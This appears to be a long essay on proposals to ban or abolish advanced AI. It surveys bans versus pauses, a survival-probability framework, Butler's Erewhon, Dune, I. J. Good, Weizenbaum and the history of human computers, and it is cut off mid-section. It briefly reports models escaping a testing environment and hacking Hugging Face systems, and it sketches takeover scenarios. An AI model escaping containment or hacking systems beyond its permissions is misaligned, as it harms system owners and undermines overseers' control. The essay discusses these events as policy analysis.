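# Abolishing thinking machines as a response to AI risk, and why AI safety has assumed they will be built

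## What abolition would mean, and how it differs from a pause or a safety rule

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), abolition means that people permanently stop building a class of intelligent machines and remove the ones that already exist. The proposal responds to the fear that advanced AI could do humanity lasting harm, including extinction. AI safety, the research field and community that works on preventing such harm, has mostly assumed that somebody will build the machines and tried to work out how to make them safe.

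The broadest term for what abolitionists want to end is "thinking machine", a machine that does work people would otherwise do by reasoning. The term can mean every computer or only a future machine cleverer than anyone alive, depending on the writer. Recent proposals mostly use the narrower terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence". AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people across nearly all of it.

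Neither term has a settled definition. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects that "human-level" doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy (it acts without supervision), high generality (it copes with many kinds of task) and high intelligence (it does them well), each at or above the level of the most capable people. On his account, the AI of early 2025 had some of these properties but not all three together.

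Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. This is hard because a modern system's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions, or even trillions, of numbers set by an automated training process, rather than from code that developers write line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can adjust those numbers by hand afterwards to give the system a particular goal.

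AI systems have improved quickly. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that AI had gone in five years from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions, and that some large technology companies credit AI with a substantial fraction of their code. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Not everyone thinks this progress points towards catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the preoccupation with extinction, who asked in 2023 how much serious attention these worries deserve.

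### Four questions to ask of any proposal

Proposals to "stop AI" can differ greatly in what they forbid, whom they apply to, how long they last, and what would end the ban.

Proposals to abolish thinking machines differ in what they would forbid. In *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical analysis of AI risk, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe three possible bans. The narrowest would keep today's AI legal but outlaw AGI, by forbidding research into systems stronger than current ones. They worry that the line between the two will be fuzzy. A wider ban would cover all machine learning, on the theory that the danger lies in the optimisation algorithms that every machine-learning system contains. The widest would cover all artificial computation, for example by outlawing programming languages. Other proposals set the limit by compute, the number of operations (FLOP) used to train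 or run an AI system.

Even the scope of a ban on superintelligence alone depends on how the word is defined. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI, uses it for AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 also includes any system capable of planning humanity's destruction or disempowerment, which could cover a machine that is mediocre at most other things.

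The scope of a ban also determines whether existing products would have to be removed. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a superintelligence, so a permanent ban on it would leave current products alone. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar told reporters, according to Scripps News. A permanent ban on machine learning would take it away, along with a great deal of other software. The public would have to give up far more, so an argument strong enough to justify banning superintelligence may be much too weak to justify banning machine learning.

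Proposals also differ in how long the restriction would last, which is hard to separate from the condition for lifting it. A 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said that governments move slowly and the pause would give regulation time to catch up. Sharma (2025) quotes him rejecting the idea that the letter would ban AI research. The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, has no end date. It calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the full text and Russell's comment that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

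Russell has a point, though perhaps a smaller one than he intends. A safety rule lets developers keep building as long as they meet requirements such as an independent audit or a working means of shutting the system down. Under the Statement, nobody may build until somebody has shown that building is safe. This would be much like a safety rule if safety is easy to show, but would amount to a permanent ban if showing it is impossible.

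Unlike a conditional ban, abolition would stay in force even if experts came to believe superintelligence was safe. Suppose that in 2050 researchers produce an argument for its safety that nearly all their colleagues accept, and the public is content. Supporters of the Statement would have no further objection under its terms. An abolitionist would still object, and would need to argue either that no such argument deserves trust when the stakes are this high, or that the machines would be bad for people even if they did exactly what they were told.

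A ban's effect also depends on whom it binds. A company or country can stop on its own, but its rivals can continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They propose a treaty, intended for all countries, that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, possibly for decades, until researchers solve the critical problems of alignment.

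| Proposal | What it forbids | How long | For whom | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Work on models more powerful than today's | A fixed term, such as six months, or until a stated event | Usually the leading developers | The date or the event |
| Pacing | Nothing outright; it limits the speed of development | As long as the participants keep it up | Companies or states that agree to it | A decision to speed up again |
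| Conditional ban | A class such as superintelligence, or training above a compute limit | Unknown in advance, possibly decades | Everyone, if it is to work | Passing a test, such as proof of safety or public consent |
| Abolition | A whole class, including any machines of that class that already exist | For good | Everyone | Nothing in the plan; only a change of mind |

Real proposals mix abolition, pauses and safety rules. The Sanders and Casar bill would abolish superintelligence through a permanent ban, but would only pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department is staffed and has written safety rules.

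Pacing is the furthest from abolition, and campaigners for a ban are impatient with it. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for pacing in 2026. Miotti replies in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that reaching superintelligence more slowly does nothing about the threat of extinction. That is true unless the extra time leads to a better understanding of how to control the machines, in which case a slower pace lowers the risk. The disagreement therefore depends on how hard alignment is.

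### Where a ban sits among the ways of surviving AI

Most writing about AI risk tells stories of how things go wrong, and a sceptic can wave each of them away as speculation. Cappelen and colleagues turn the exercise round. They begin with an argument that AI will destroy humanity, and then ask what would have to happen for people to survive. The argument has two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
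2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

"Extremely powerful" here means having whatever capabilities it takes to threaten human survival. These may fall short of superintelligence. Millions of AIs of roughly human ability might be enough if they were in charge of weapons systems and large parts of the economy, in which case a ban on superintelligence alone would be too narrow. The time frame is a few thousand years. Failure to survive here means extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. This is close to the field's definition of existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

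People survive if either premise is false, and each can be false in two ways. AI may never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, either because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). Or AI may become that powerful and people may still survive, either because its goals give it no reason to destroy them (alignment) or because they can reliably detect and disable any system with that goal (oversight). Abolition is a cultural plateau, and so is a conditional ban for as long as it holds.

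The authors treat the four as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. Write *t*, *b*, *a* and *o* for the chances that a technical limit, a ban, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the supposition that the layers before it have failed. The probability of destruction is then

P(doom) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working, the risk of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each, the risk is about 66%, and at 90% each, it is 0.01%. A ninefold difference in each layer's chance of failure therefore becomes a 6,561-fold difference in the risk of destruction. These inputs are illustrations that nobody has measured, but the arithmetic does show how much confidence optimists need. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us, keeping the total risk below 5% requires at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight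 will work.

The formula also gives a rough idea of what a ban is worth. A ban's chance of success reduces the risk by the same proportion whatever the other numbers are. One of the paper's imagined forecasters considers a ban the most promising option, giving it a 30% chance of success, compared with 5% for a technical limit, 20% for alignment and 10% for oversight. That forecaster's risk of destruction is about 48%. If the ban had no chance of success and the other numbers stayed the same, the risk would be about 68%. An option with a 30% chance of success is therefore well worth having, provided that pursuing it does not damage the other layers.

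The four layers may not cover every way humanity could survive. The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested another, in which many superhuman AIs exist and the friendly ones restrain the others. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth survival story. They also agree that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubt that it overestimates the risk by much.

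### Why a ban is hard to get and harder to keep

Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to a ban. First, there is no worldwide agreement that AI threatens human existence. Second, governments and companies have strong reasons to want powerful AI, and it becomes harder to give up as people build it more deeply into their economies and private lives. Third, developers are racing each other. Each stands to gain the rewards of winning, while everyone bears the risk, so they may fail to stop together even if they all believe the technology is too dangerous.

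The lack of agreement is the obstacle that has changed most, though the race has continued. In an April 2024 interview, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said "we don't have an emergency". By September 2026 he was among those asking for a slower pace, and more than 70 British lawmakers were asking for a ban on superintelligence, which the British government said was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

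A ban might still come about in one of three ways. Governments might reason their way to one, much as humanity came to end chattel slavery. AI systems might persuade people to adopt one. Or an accident might lead to one, which is the route the authors discuss most. They expect this only if the accident is large, an AI system clearly caused it, and nobody can plausibly say that a small fix would have prevented it. The Hugging Face break-in fits the second condition well but the other two less well, since it killed nobody and a company can always promise a stronger testing environment.

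Successful safety work can therefore make a ban less likely, by preventing the accident that would have led to one. Suppose that in 2030 a safety technique stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and by 2040 developers have a system that defeats the technique and kills everyone. The paper does not conclude that people should let accidents happen, and it rejects causing them. It does argue that researchers who take a ban seriously should prepare to turn an accident into policy when one comes. Nobody knows how often making AI safer would make it harder to stop.

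An accident may also never come in the right form. Kate Vredenburgh's *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a response to the taxonomy, raises the problem of risk that builds up gradually. If each year of development adds only a little danger, no single year gives an obvious reason to stop. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this is true politically. But they answer that, in principle, each year's work also makes the next year's more likely and harder to reverse, and at some point the accumulated risk must cross whatever limit a cautious decision-maker has set. They think a precautionary rule, applied ideally, would eventually require a ban, even if nobody could say exactly when.

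Keeping the ban in place is the harder problem. To count as survival under the paper's definition, it has to last for thousands of years, and the precedents are much shorter. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and reactor accidents held back nuclear power, but neither effect has lasted even 150 years. A ban with a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing each year has only about a 37% chance of lasting a millennium. Oversight faces the same problem, because it must also succeed every year, against machines that keep improving. The long horizon is therefore no reason to prefer building the machines and overseeing them. It is a reason to doubt that one generation can finish the job of maintaining a ban, and to ask what a shorter ban would achieve.

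Three questions remain. Is the case for abolition strong enough to justify what people would give up? Why did the researchers who most feared thinking machines mostly set that option aside? If the machines were abolished, who would do their work, and how well?

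## The first calls to destroy or forbid thinking machines, 1863 to 1976

The proposal to get rid of machines before they overtake people is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who had been reading Darwin, wrote it under the name Cellarius. He argued that people were themselves building the creature that would succeed them as ruler of the earth. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints the whole letter, which ends with a call to destroy "every machine of every sort".

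Butler rewrote the letter twice over the next nine years, and it grew into "The Book of the Machines", three chapters of his 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon*. The narrator finds a country whose people destroyed most of their machinery about five hundred years earlier, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them. Butler targeted machinery in general in both texts because he thought simple machines were the ancestors of cleverer ones.

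### The argument of the treatise

With the jokes and digressions removed, the Erewhonian author's case has four steps:

1. Machines improve much faster than living things. Suppose that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and compare their progress with what machines have achieved in the last thousand.
2. People come to depend on machines. Stripped of every tool and of the knowledge to make more, humanity would die out in six weeks. Steam power has already let the population grow beyond what people could support without it.
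3. Dependence takes away the power to stop. Anyone who neglects the best machines loses to competitors who use them, and a sudden general withdrawal would bring anarchy.
4. Stopping therefore becomes harder the longer people wait, so they should do it early, while the machines are still harmless.

In *The Book of the Machines*, the author says he fears no existing machine. He wants to destroy harmless ones because of the "extraordinary rapidity" with which they are turning into something else. His third step also fits the race between today's AI developers.

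He answers several objections. Machines seem to have no consciousness, but the hot, lifeless early earth would have seemed to have none either, and consciousness arose there. Machines need human help to reproduce, but red clover needs the bumblebee, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. A harder objection is that machines exist only because they are useful, so people will scrap any that stop serving them. He replies that the servant becomes the master by steps too small to notice. People accept whatever gives them better food and cheaper clothes, and no open clash occurs that might alarm them.

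In this story, people lose control even though no machine is hostile. Some Erewhonians were content with the prospect because they thought the machines would probably treat people as kindly as people treat their dogs. Such a complete loss of autonomy could still count as a failure to survive under the definition that Cappelen and colleagues use.

The third step is the weakest. Butler makes it true by definition in the 1863 letter by treating the objection that people cannot give up their machines as proof that they are already slaves. But people would also starve without wheat, and that doesn't make them slaves to it. Dependence does show that stopping gets harder over time. This supports acting early if the danger is real, though every early abolition also has to destroy things that have so far done only good.

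### The 271-year rule

The treatise called for Erewhon to destroy everything invented in the previous 300 years. Its author would have preferred 500 but was willing to compromise. The Erewhonians then argued for several years, mainly about whether to spare a kind of mangle (a machine for pressing laundry) that washerwomen liked. They finally ruled it dangerous and settled on 271 years, which was just long enough to include the mangle among the machines to be destroyed.

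A cutoff date is easy to apply because nobody has to judge how dangerous a particular device is, but this also makes it a poor guide to danger. A limit on the compute used to train AI is similarly easy to apply and open to a similar objection, although compute is at least somewhat related to what a system can do.

The Erewhonians fought a civil war over their decision, which is said to have killed half the population. The "anti-machinists" used every known improvement in weaponry against the "machinists", and the war produced several new weapons. After the anti-machinists won, they wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and all the books on mechanics.

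Even this did not destroy the knowledge. About three hundred years later, when feelings had cooled, antiquarians searched for the surviving fragments and worked out what each machine had done. By then no sane person wanted to use one, and in Butler's story custom kept the ban in place even after the knowledge had been recovered.

### Machines as extra limbs, and whether Butler meant any of it

Only one Erewhonian seriously tried to answer the treatise. He argued that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, a pocket-book holds part of the memory, and a train is a fast foot that five hundred people can share. Other animals wait for their bodies to change, while humans, whom he called "machinate" mammals, add the parts they want. If he was right, the rapidly improving machines are parts of people, and there is no rival species to fear.

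The reply works well for spades, which do nothing until somebody picks them up. It is less convincing for machines that regulate themselves, which Butler had singled out in 1863. The limb theorist also feared that machines would protect weak people from competition and let the human body waste away. He noted that only millionaires can afford a full set of external limbs, and thought this explained why the poor respect the rich.

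Butler probably didn't want anyone to destroy machines. In his letter, he praises the future machines as "glorious creatures", free of envy, greed and guilt, shortly before demanding war on them. The narrator of *Erewhon* thinks the Erewhonians did themselves serious harm by giving up machinery because they were misled by a philosopher with a reputation for learning. When reviewers took the chapters on machines for an attack on Darwin, Butler denied it in the preface to the second edition. He hinted that his real target was another book, which he didn't name, and described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

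He seems to have taken the idea that machines are limbs more seriously. Soon after the first article he published a second, which treated machines from a different point of view and became the basis of the limb theorist's reply. In the 1901 preface he wrote that a theory he had published in 1877, and still considered sound, came from this second article.

Butler's argument may be stronger than he thought. He knew that his comparison between machines and species was loose, but the steps about dependence and competition don't rely on it. They require only that machines be useful enough for people to build their lives around them.

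### Herbert's ban and its price

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) takes place about ten thousand years after a successful revolt against thinking machines, the Butlerian Jihad. The name appears to refer to Samuel Butler, and Pessimists Archive repeats the common belief that his letter inspired it. Opponents of AI such as Erik Hoel have since drawn on both writers.

The revolt left behind a commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Herbert's glossary lists the targets as computers, thinking machines and conscious robots, a much narrower class than Butler's. Herbert's characters use aircraft and force shields, and they may use any other machine that doesn't do the work of a mind.

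Herbert's reason for the ban is also different. Early in the novel, the Reverend Mother Mohiam explains that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only allowed other people with machines to enslave them. The limb theorist had noticed something similar about millionaires, but Mohiam describes it from the side of those without the limbs.

Alignment would remove the danger that machines will pursue their own goals, but it could worsen the danger that some people will use machines to dominate others, since a perfectly obedient machine is what a tyrant wants. Herbert's argument concerns the second danger, so it applies even to machines well short of superintelligence, provided that few enough people control them.

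In *Dune* (1965), Frank Herbert gives the causes of the Jihad only a few lines. Many readers know it as a war against robot overlords because of prequels that Kevin J. Anderson and Herbert's son Brian wrote after Herbert died in 1986. This version starts with *The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), in which an artificial intelligence called Omnius rules enslaved humans.

He gives much more space to what people did afterwards. Mohiam believes that the revolt took away a crutch and forced human minds to develop. Schools arose to train them, and some of their graduates are mentats, who absorb large amounts of information, calculate, plan wars and advise rulers on strategy. Mentats are a human-cognition substitute: trained, organised or biologically enhanced people who do work that would otherwise go to machines. In the real world, offices of human calculators had existed until shortly before Herbert wrote,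 but they did only arithmetic.

Mentats are impressive but unreliable. Thufir Hawat, who serves the novel's heroes, suspects the duke's partner of treason and misses the real traitor, the family doctor. After the enemy captures Hawat, they exploit his talents by encouraging his false suspicion and secretly giving him a poison that will kill him unless he regularly receives an antidote. Their previous mentat, Piter de Vries, was a sadist. A ruler can evidently misinform or misuse a human calculator, who, unlike a pocket calculator, can suffer as a result.

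The wider society suffers as well. An emperor and noble families rule planets as hereditary property. Ships can travel between the stars only because the Spacing Guild's navigators take a drug, the spice, that lets them foresee a safe path. The Guild has used this skill to monopolize interstellar travel. The spice comes from a single planet, so rulers fight over it. Mohiam's sisterhood, the Bene Gesserit, has spent generations arranging births to breed a man with superhuman mental powers.

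These institutions are fictional, so they are not evidence of what a real ban would cause, but they show a gap in the reason Herbert gives for the ban in *Dune*. If people banned thinking machines to stop a few from enslaving the rest, they would also have to stop whoever controls the best-trained minds from doing the same, which nobody in the novel has managed.

### Good's case for building the machine soon

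By 1965 some mathematicians took Butler's prospect literally. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, which Turing compared to what happens in *Erewhon*. His wartime colleague I. J. Good also expected machines to overtake people, and concluded that people should hurry to build them.

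*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that it would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

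Good opens the paper by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, the opposite of Butler's call to destroy machines. Much of the rest is about how to build one, in particular how the brain represents meaning and recalls information.

The intelligence explosion explains why such a machine would be powerful, but the argument that we have a duty to build it early needs two more premises. Another threat to humanity must be serious enough to make waiting dangerous, and the machine must be likely enough to be docile.

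Some invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff between building now and waiting. Suppose that other dangers have a 1% chance each year of destroying humanity, that a docile machine would end those dangers, and that fifty more years of research would guarantee docility. Waiting would then carry a risk of about 39%. Building now would be much safer if a machine built today had a 10% chance of turning on its makers, but waiting would be safer if that chance were 50%. An abolitionist would reject the assumption that any amount of research could guarantee docility, and might add that people can reduce the other dangers without the machine.

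### Weizenbaum and the tasks that demand wisdom

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought his colleagues had stopped asking whether to build things at all. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) wrote that sensible people could see that large data banks and computer networks threatened them, but out of technological habit they asked what "electronic wizardry" would make these systems safe. A simple person might instead ask, "Do we need these things?" Abolitionists make much the same complaint about AI safety today.

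Butler's letter may have reached him through the historian Lewis Mumford. Rekveld, in *darwin among the machines*, notes that Mumford discussed the letter in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), a book that Weizenbaum cited in his essay. But Weizenbaum's doubts owed more to his own experience. He had fled Nazi Germany with his parents at thirteen, and in the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot best known for imitating a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him build it, and yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, according to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*

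Weizenbaum set out his position at length in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, described it as a book about the immorality of applying computers to tasks that only humans ought to do. Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes the central passage. Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may even be correct, but objects that computers would reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He argues that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, people ought not to give them tasks that demand wisdom.

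The computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, read the book as denying that computers could ever reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. His objection was that people learn about human life by living one, while a computer must acquire its knowledge in some other way, so its intelligence will always be alien to part of human affairs. Neither better performance nor proof of safety would remove this objection.

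The two men disagreed most sharply about psychotherapy by machine. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with it if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm came with the cure. He feared that patients who received therapy from a computer would come to see themselves as objects, and that this view would spread through the culture. He presented this as a belief, but researchers could test it. If patients kept their self-respect after therapy from a machine, that part of his case would fail.

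His argument about responsibility does not depend on how patients feel. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes his 1972 warning that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves nobody with a basis for challenging it. A defendant can demand a judge's reasons and appeal against them, but this is much harder if the decision comes from a large program that no single person understands. Better explanations of how a program works would solve part of this problem, though someone would still have to answer for the decision.

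Weizenbaum wanted computer scientists to renounce two kinds of work. The first was replacing people in functions that involve respect, understanding and love. The second was any application with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, unless it met a pressing human need that could not readily be met another way. He applied the second criterion to speech recognition because he believed that its military sponsor wanted it for an automated battlefield and that governments would use it to listen in on conversations. Good's ultraintelligent machine would also fall into the second category, since nobody could foresee what it would do or be sure of reversing the effects.

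Weizenbaum wanted to restrict what people use computers for, not to abolish computers. He told McCarthy that history cannot be reversed and that considering a technology's drawbacks was not anti-technological. The public would give up far less under such a restriction than the Erewhonians did under theirs, but it is harder to enforce on a general-purpose machine, because the same system can draft a letter and give psychiatric advice. Somebody also has to decide which tasks demand wisdom. Weizenbaum didn't think people needed experts to guide them on moral questions, so he would have left that decision to the public.

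## When people did the computing, 1790s to 1950s

Weizenbaum wanted to keep certain tasks away from computers. A ban on the machines themselves would also return to people the work that computers already do. People once did one part of that work, calculation, on a large scale. Until electronic machines took over in the 1950s, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. These human computers, the nearest real equivalent of Herbert's mentats, worked out the paths of comets and artillery shells and filled books with mathematical tables.

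Grier, in *When Computers Were Human*, starts the history of human computers with Halley's comet. In 1758 the French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut and two friends, Joseph Lalande and Reine Lepaute, spent nearly five months at a table in the Luxembourg Palace, calculating the comet's path under the pull of the Sun, Jupiter and Saturn. Their predicted date for its return was off by 31 days. Grier (2001), in *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age*, reports that a rival, Jean d'Alembert, thought the work "more laborious than deep". A set of tables with hundreds of thousands of entries needed more organisation than this three-person calculation.

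### De Prony's logarithm factory

In the 1790s France was adopting decimal units, including a decimal division of the right angle, so its surveyors needed new trigonometric tables. They also needed logarithms, which let people multiply large numbers by adding. In 1793 Lazare Carnot, who was helping to direct the war effort, gave the job of making the tables to Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge of the national land survey.

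De Prony, in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, recalled opening a book by Adam Smith at random, finding the passage on how pin-makers divide their work, and deciding to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins". Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, is wary of this story, because de Prony also credited classes he was giving at the École Polytechnique, which did not yet exist. Whatever the inspiration, the work went like this:

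1. Five or six mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas and decided how many digits to carry.
2. Calculators who knew calculus used the formulas to work out exact values at regular intervals, called pivots, and the differences needed to get from one pivot to the next. They entered these on a sheet.
3. The largest group, the adders, filled in the rest of the sheet. They only added and subtracted.
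4. The calculators checked the sheets that came back.

The third step relies on the method of differences. A first difference is the gap between one entry in a table and the next, a second difference is the gap between successive first differences, and so on. For the cubes of whole numbers, the third difference is always 6:

| Number | Cube | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
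|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 19 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 37 | 24 | 6 |
| 4 | 64 | 61 | 30 | 6 |
| 5 | 125 | 91 | 36 | 6 |

A calculator has to supply only the top row. An adder gets each later entry by adding the number directly above it to the number on that number's right, so 8 is 1 + 7 and 19 is 7 + 12. The adder can continue the table indefinitely without multiplying or knowing what a cube is.

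The differences of logarithms never become exactly constant, but over a short stretch the higher ones change very little. Suppose an adder starts from the logarithm of 100 with three differences, all to eight decimals, and treats the third as constant. The logarithm of 101 comes out correctly as 2.00432137. By 105 the adder has 2.02118935, but the correct value is 2.02118930. The error tends to grow with each step, so the calculators had to supply a new pivot before it mattered. In the main table of logarithms they did so every 200 numbers and used up to six differences.

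The calculators could also use the pivots to catch mistakes. When an adder reached the next pivot, they could compare the last line with a value they had worked out independently. Two teams also did all the arithmetic separately. The adders could have reduced the error by working forwards from one pivot and backwards from the next until they met, but Roegel points out that they would then have had no easy way to check the values in the middle.

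### How many people, and how good the tables were

De Prony wrote in 1801 that he had employed 60 or 80 computers, and in 1832 that there had been 150 to 200. Grier puts the number at about 80 and describes most of them as former servants of the aristocracy. Roegel examined the payroll and concluded that there were probably never more than 20 or 25. He also thinks historians have made too much of the story that the computers were hairdressers whom the Revolution had put out of work, since perhaps only two or three were.

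Rough arithmetic supports the low figure. Roegel assumes 400,000 values, each computed twice, and an average of 100 correct values per person per day. That makes 8,000 days of work, which 16 people could finish in 500 days. The payroll is better evidence than de Prony's memory, and it weakens the legend that anybody could do the job, because one of the adders was probably a trained map-maker.

The human computers were employees with ordinary grievances. Louis Saget, who said he computed 200 logarithms a day and was one of the best, complained that he earned 2,600 francs a year while the others earned 3,400. De Prony raised his pay to 3,000.

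The computers finished around the middle of 1796, but funding ran out and nobody published the full tables. Roegel thinks the tables would have been more accurate if de Prony's staff had taken more care over some of the pivots. The instructions also left much unspecified, such as when to round a number, and some workers seem to have decided for themselves. Much of the weakness therefore came from the planning, which needed the most skill.

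Babbage, in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), argued that dividing mental work lets an employer buy exactly the skill each step requires. The adders' step required so little skill that Babbage had already begun designing a machine to do it, the Difference Engine. According to Grier, he claimed it would have cut de Prony's staff from 96 to 12, though he never completed a full version. Breaking a job into steps that need no understanding makes ordinary people reliable at it, but also makes it easier to build a machine that replaces them. The work that people could most easily take back under a ban is probably also the work at which machines most outperform them.

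### Boys, women and the unemployed

Many later computers were people with few other ways into science. George Airy, who took over Britain's Royal Observatory in 1835, had boys aged 13 to 20 compute on a rigorous schedule. The Harvard Observatory began hiring young women in 1876. During the First World War most of the new computers were women, many of them college graduates. Grier thinks that some human computers were nearly the equals of the scientists they served, and might have become scientists themselves if their class, education, sex or ethnicity had not barred them. He borrows Dickens's phrase "a stern room with a deadly statistical clock in it" to describe the atmosphere of a computing office, according to a review of his book in The New Atlantis.

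The best evidence of what untrained people could do is the Mathematical Tables Project, which the Works Progress Administration (WPA), a Depression-era public jobs agency, set up in New York in 1938. At its peak the project employed about 450 people, which made it the largest computing organisation in the world, according to *Prehistory*, a history by the US standards institute NIST. MAA's *Mathematics for the Unemployed* counts 12 mathematicians, or about one for every 38 human computers.

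The chief mathematician was Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate but could not find a job in mathematics. The project's director, Arnold Lowan, recruited her after noticing how good her homework was in his evening class on relativity. In Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005), Grier describes the people in charge of the project as mathematicians with advanced degrees whom nobody would hire during the Depression, among them women, Jews, black people and disabled people.

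Most of the computers knew little arithmetic, and the planners arranged the work so that they needed to learn little more. Most only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two did all the division. Since the computers did not understand negative numbers, the planners had them use black and red pencils. A sign on the wall stated that black plus black makes black and red plus red makes red. Anyone who had one of each colour to add had to hand the sheet to Group 2.

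Blanch devised self-checking methods, much like those of bookkeeping, and a separate group looked for errors afterwards. The mathematicians also used differences to test finished tables, because a small mistake produces a conspicuous pattern in the differences. If somebody enters 65 instead of 64 in the column of cubes above, the third differences around it become 7, 3, 9 and 5 instead of all being 6.

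*A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)* (Roegel, 2017) describes how the staff checked one of their largest works. They calculated each logarithm to 20 decimals in order to print 16. They then added the results in groups of ten and compared the totals with those of another table, which covered most of the numbers from 10,000 to 100,000. They found no error in either table, though by Grier's account most of the workforce did not understand division.

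The project published 28 volumes of tables according to Grier and 37 according to NIST, probably because they count different things. Its output is poor evidence of how fast people can calculate, since the WPA wanted to employ as many people as possible. *The Mathematical Tables Project*, an article by the US National Security Agency, notes that most of the workers used pencil and paper even though desk calculators were fairly common. They got little respect despite the quality of their work, because scientists looked down on relief work. Some did calculations for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, without knowing what the calculations were for.

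### The work that nobody divided

In both Paris and New York, ordinary workers were reliable because someone who knew calculus had already chosen the formula, decided how much error to allow and turned the remaining work into sums. Neither project tried to give this planning to the workers who did the sums.

The two projects are therefore good evidence that people with little schooling can carry out a planned calculation almost without error, but not that organised people could match a machine at judging a legal case, translating a letter or doing research. Nobody has a procedure that reduces those tasks to steps as simple as addition, and there is no known value, like the next pivot in a table, to check an answer against.

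Tables also help only with questions that somebody can foresee. Time's *Azimuth Project* describes a relief project in Philadelphia, where about 250 workers and eight supervisors prepared tables for navigators. Working out a position from the stars could take up to 15 minutes, by which time an aircraft flying at 200 miles per hour had moved 50 miles. The tables cut this to a few seconds. The slow work of preparing them was worth doing because many navigators would look up the same answers. Tables cannot replace a machine that drafts letters, because nobody can compute a letter before knowing what it is about.

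### Hand computing against machines

During the Second World War, people and machines competed directly at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bombs. In 1943 the mathematician Donald Flanders organised a hand-computing group made up mainly of scientists' wives, according to Los Alamos Science (1983). The group used desk calculators, which broke down so often that the physicists Richard Feynman and Nicholas Metropolis began repairing them.

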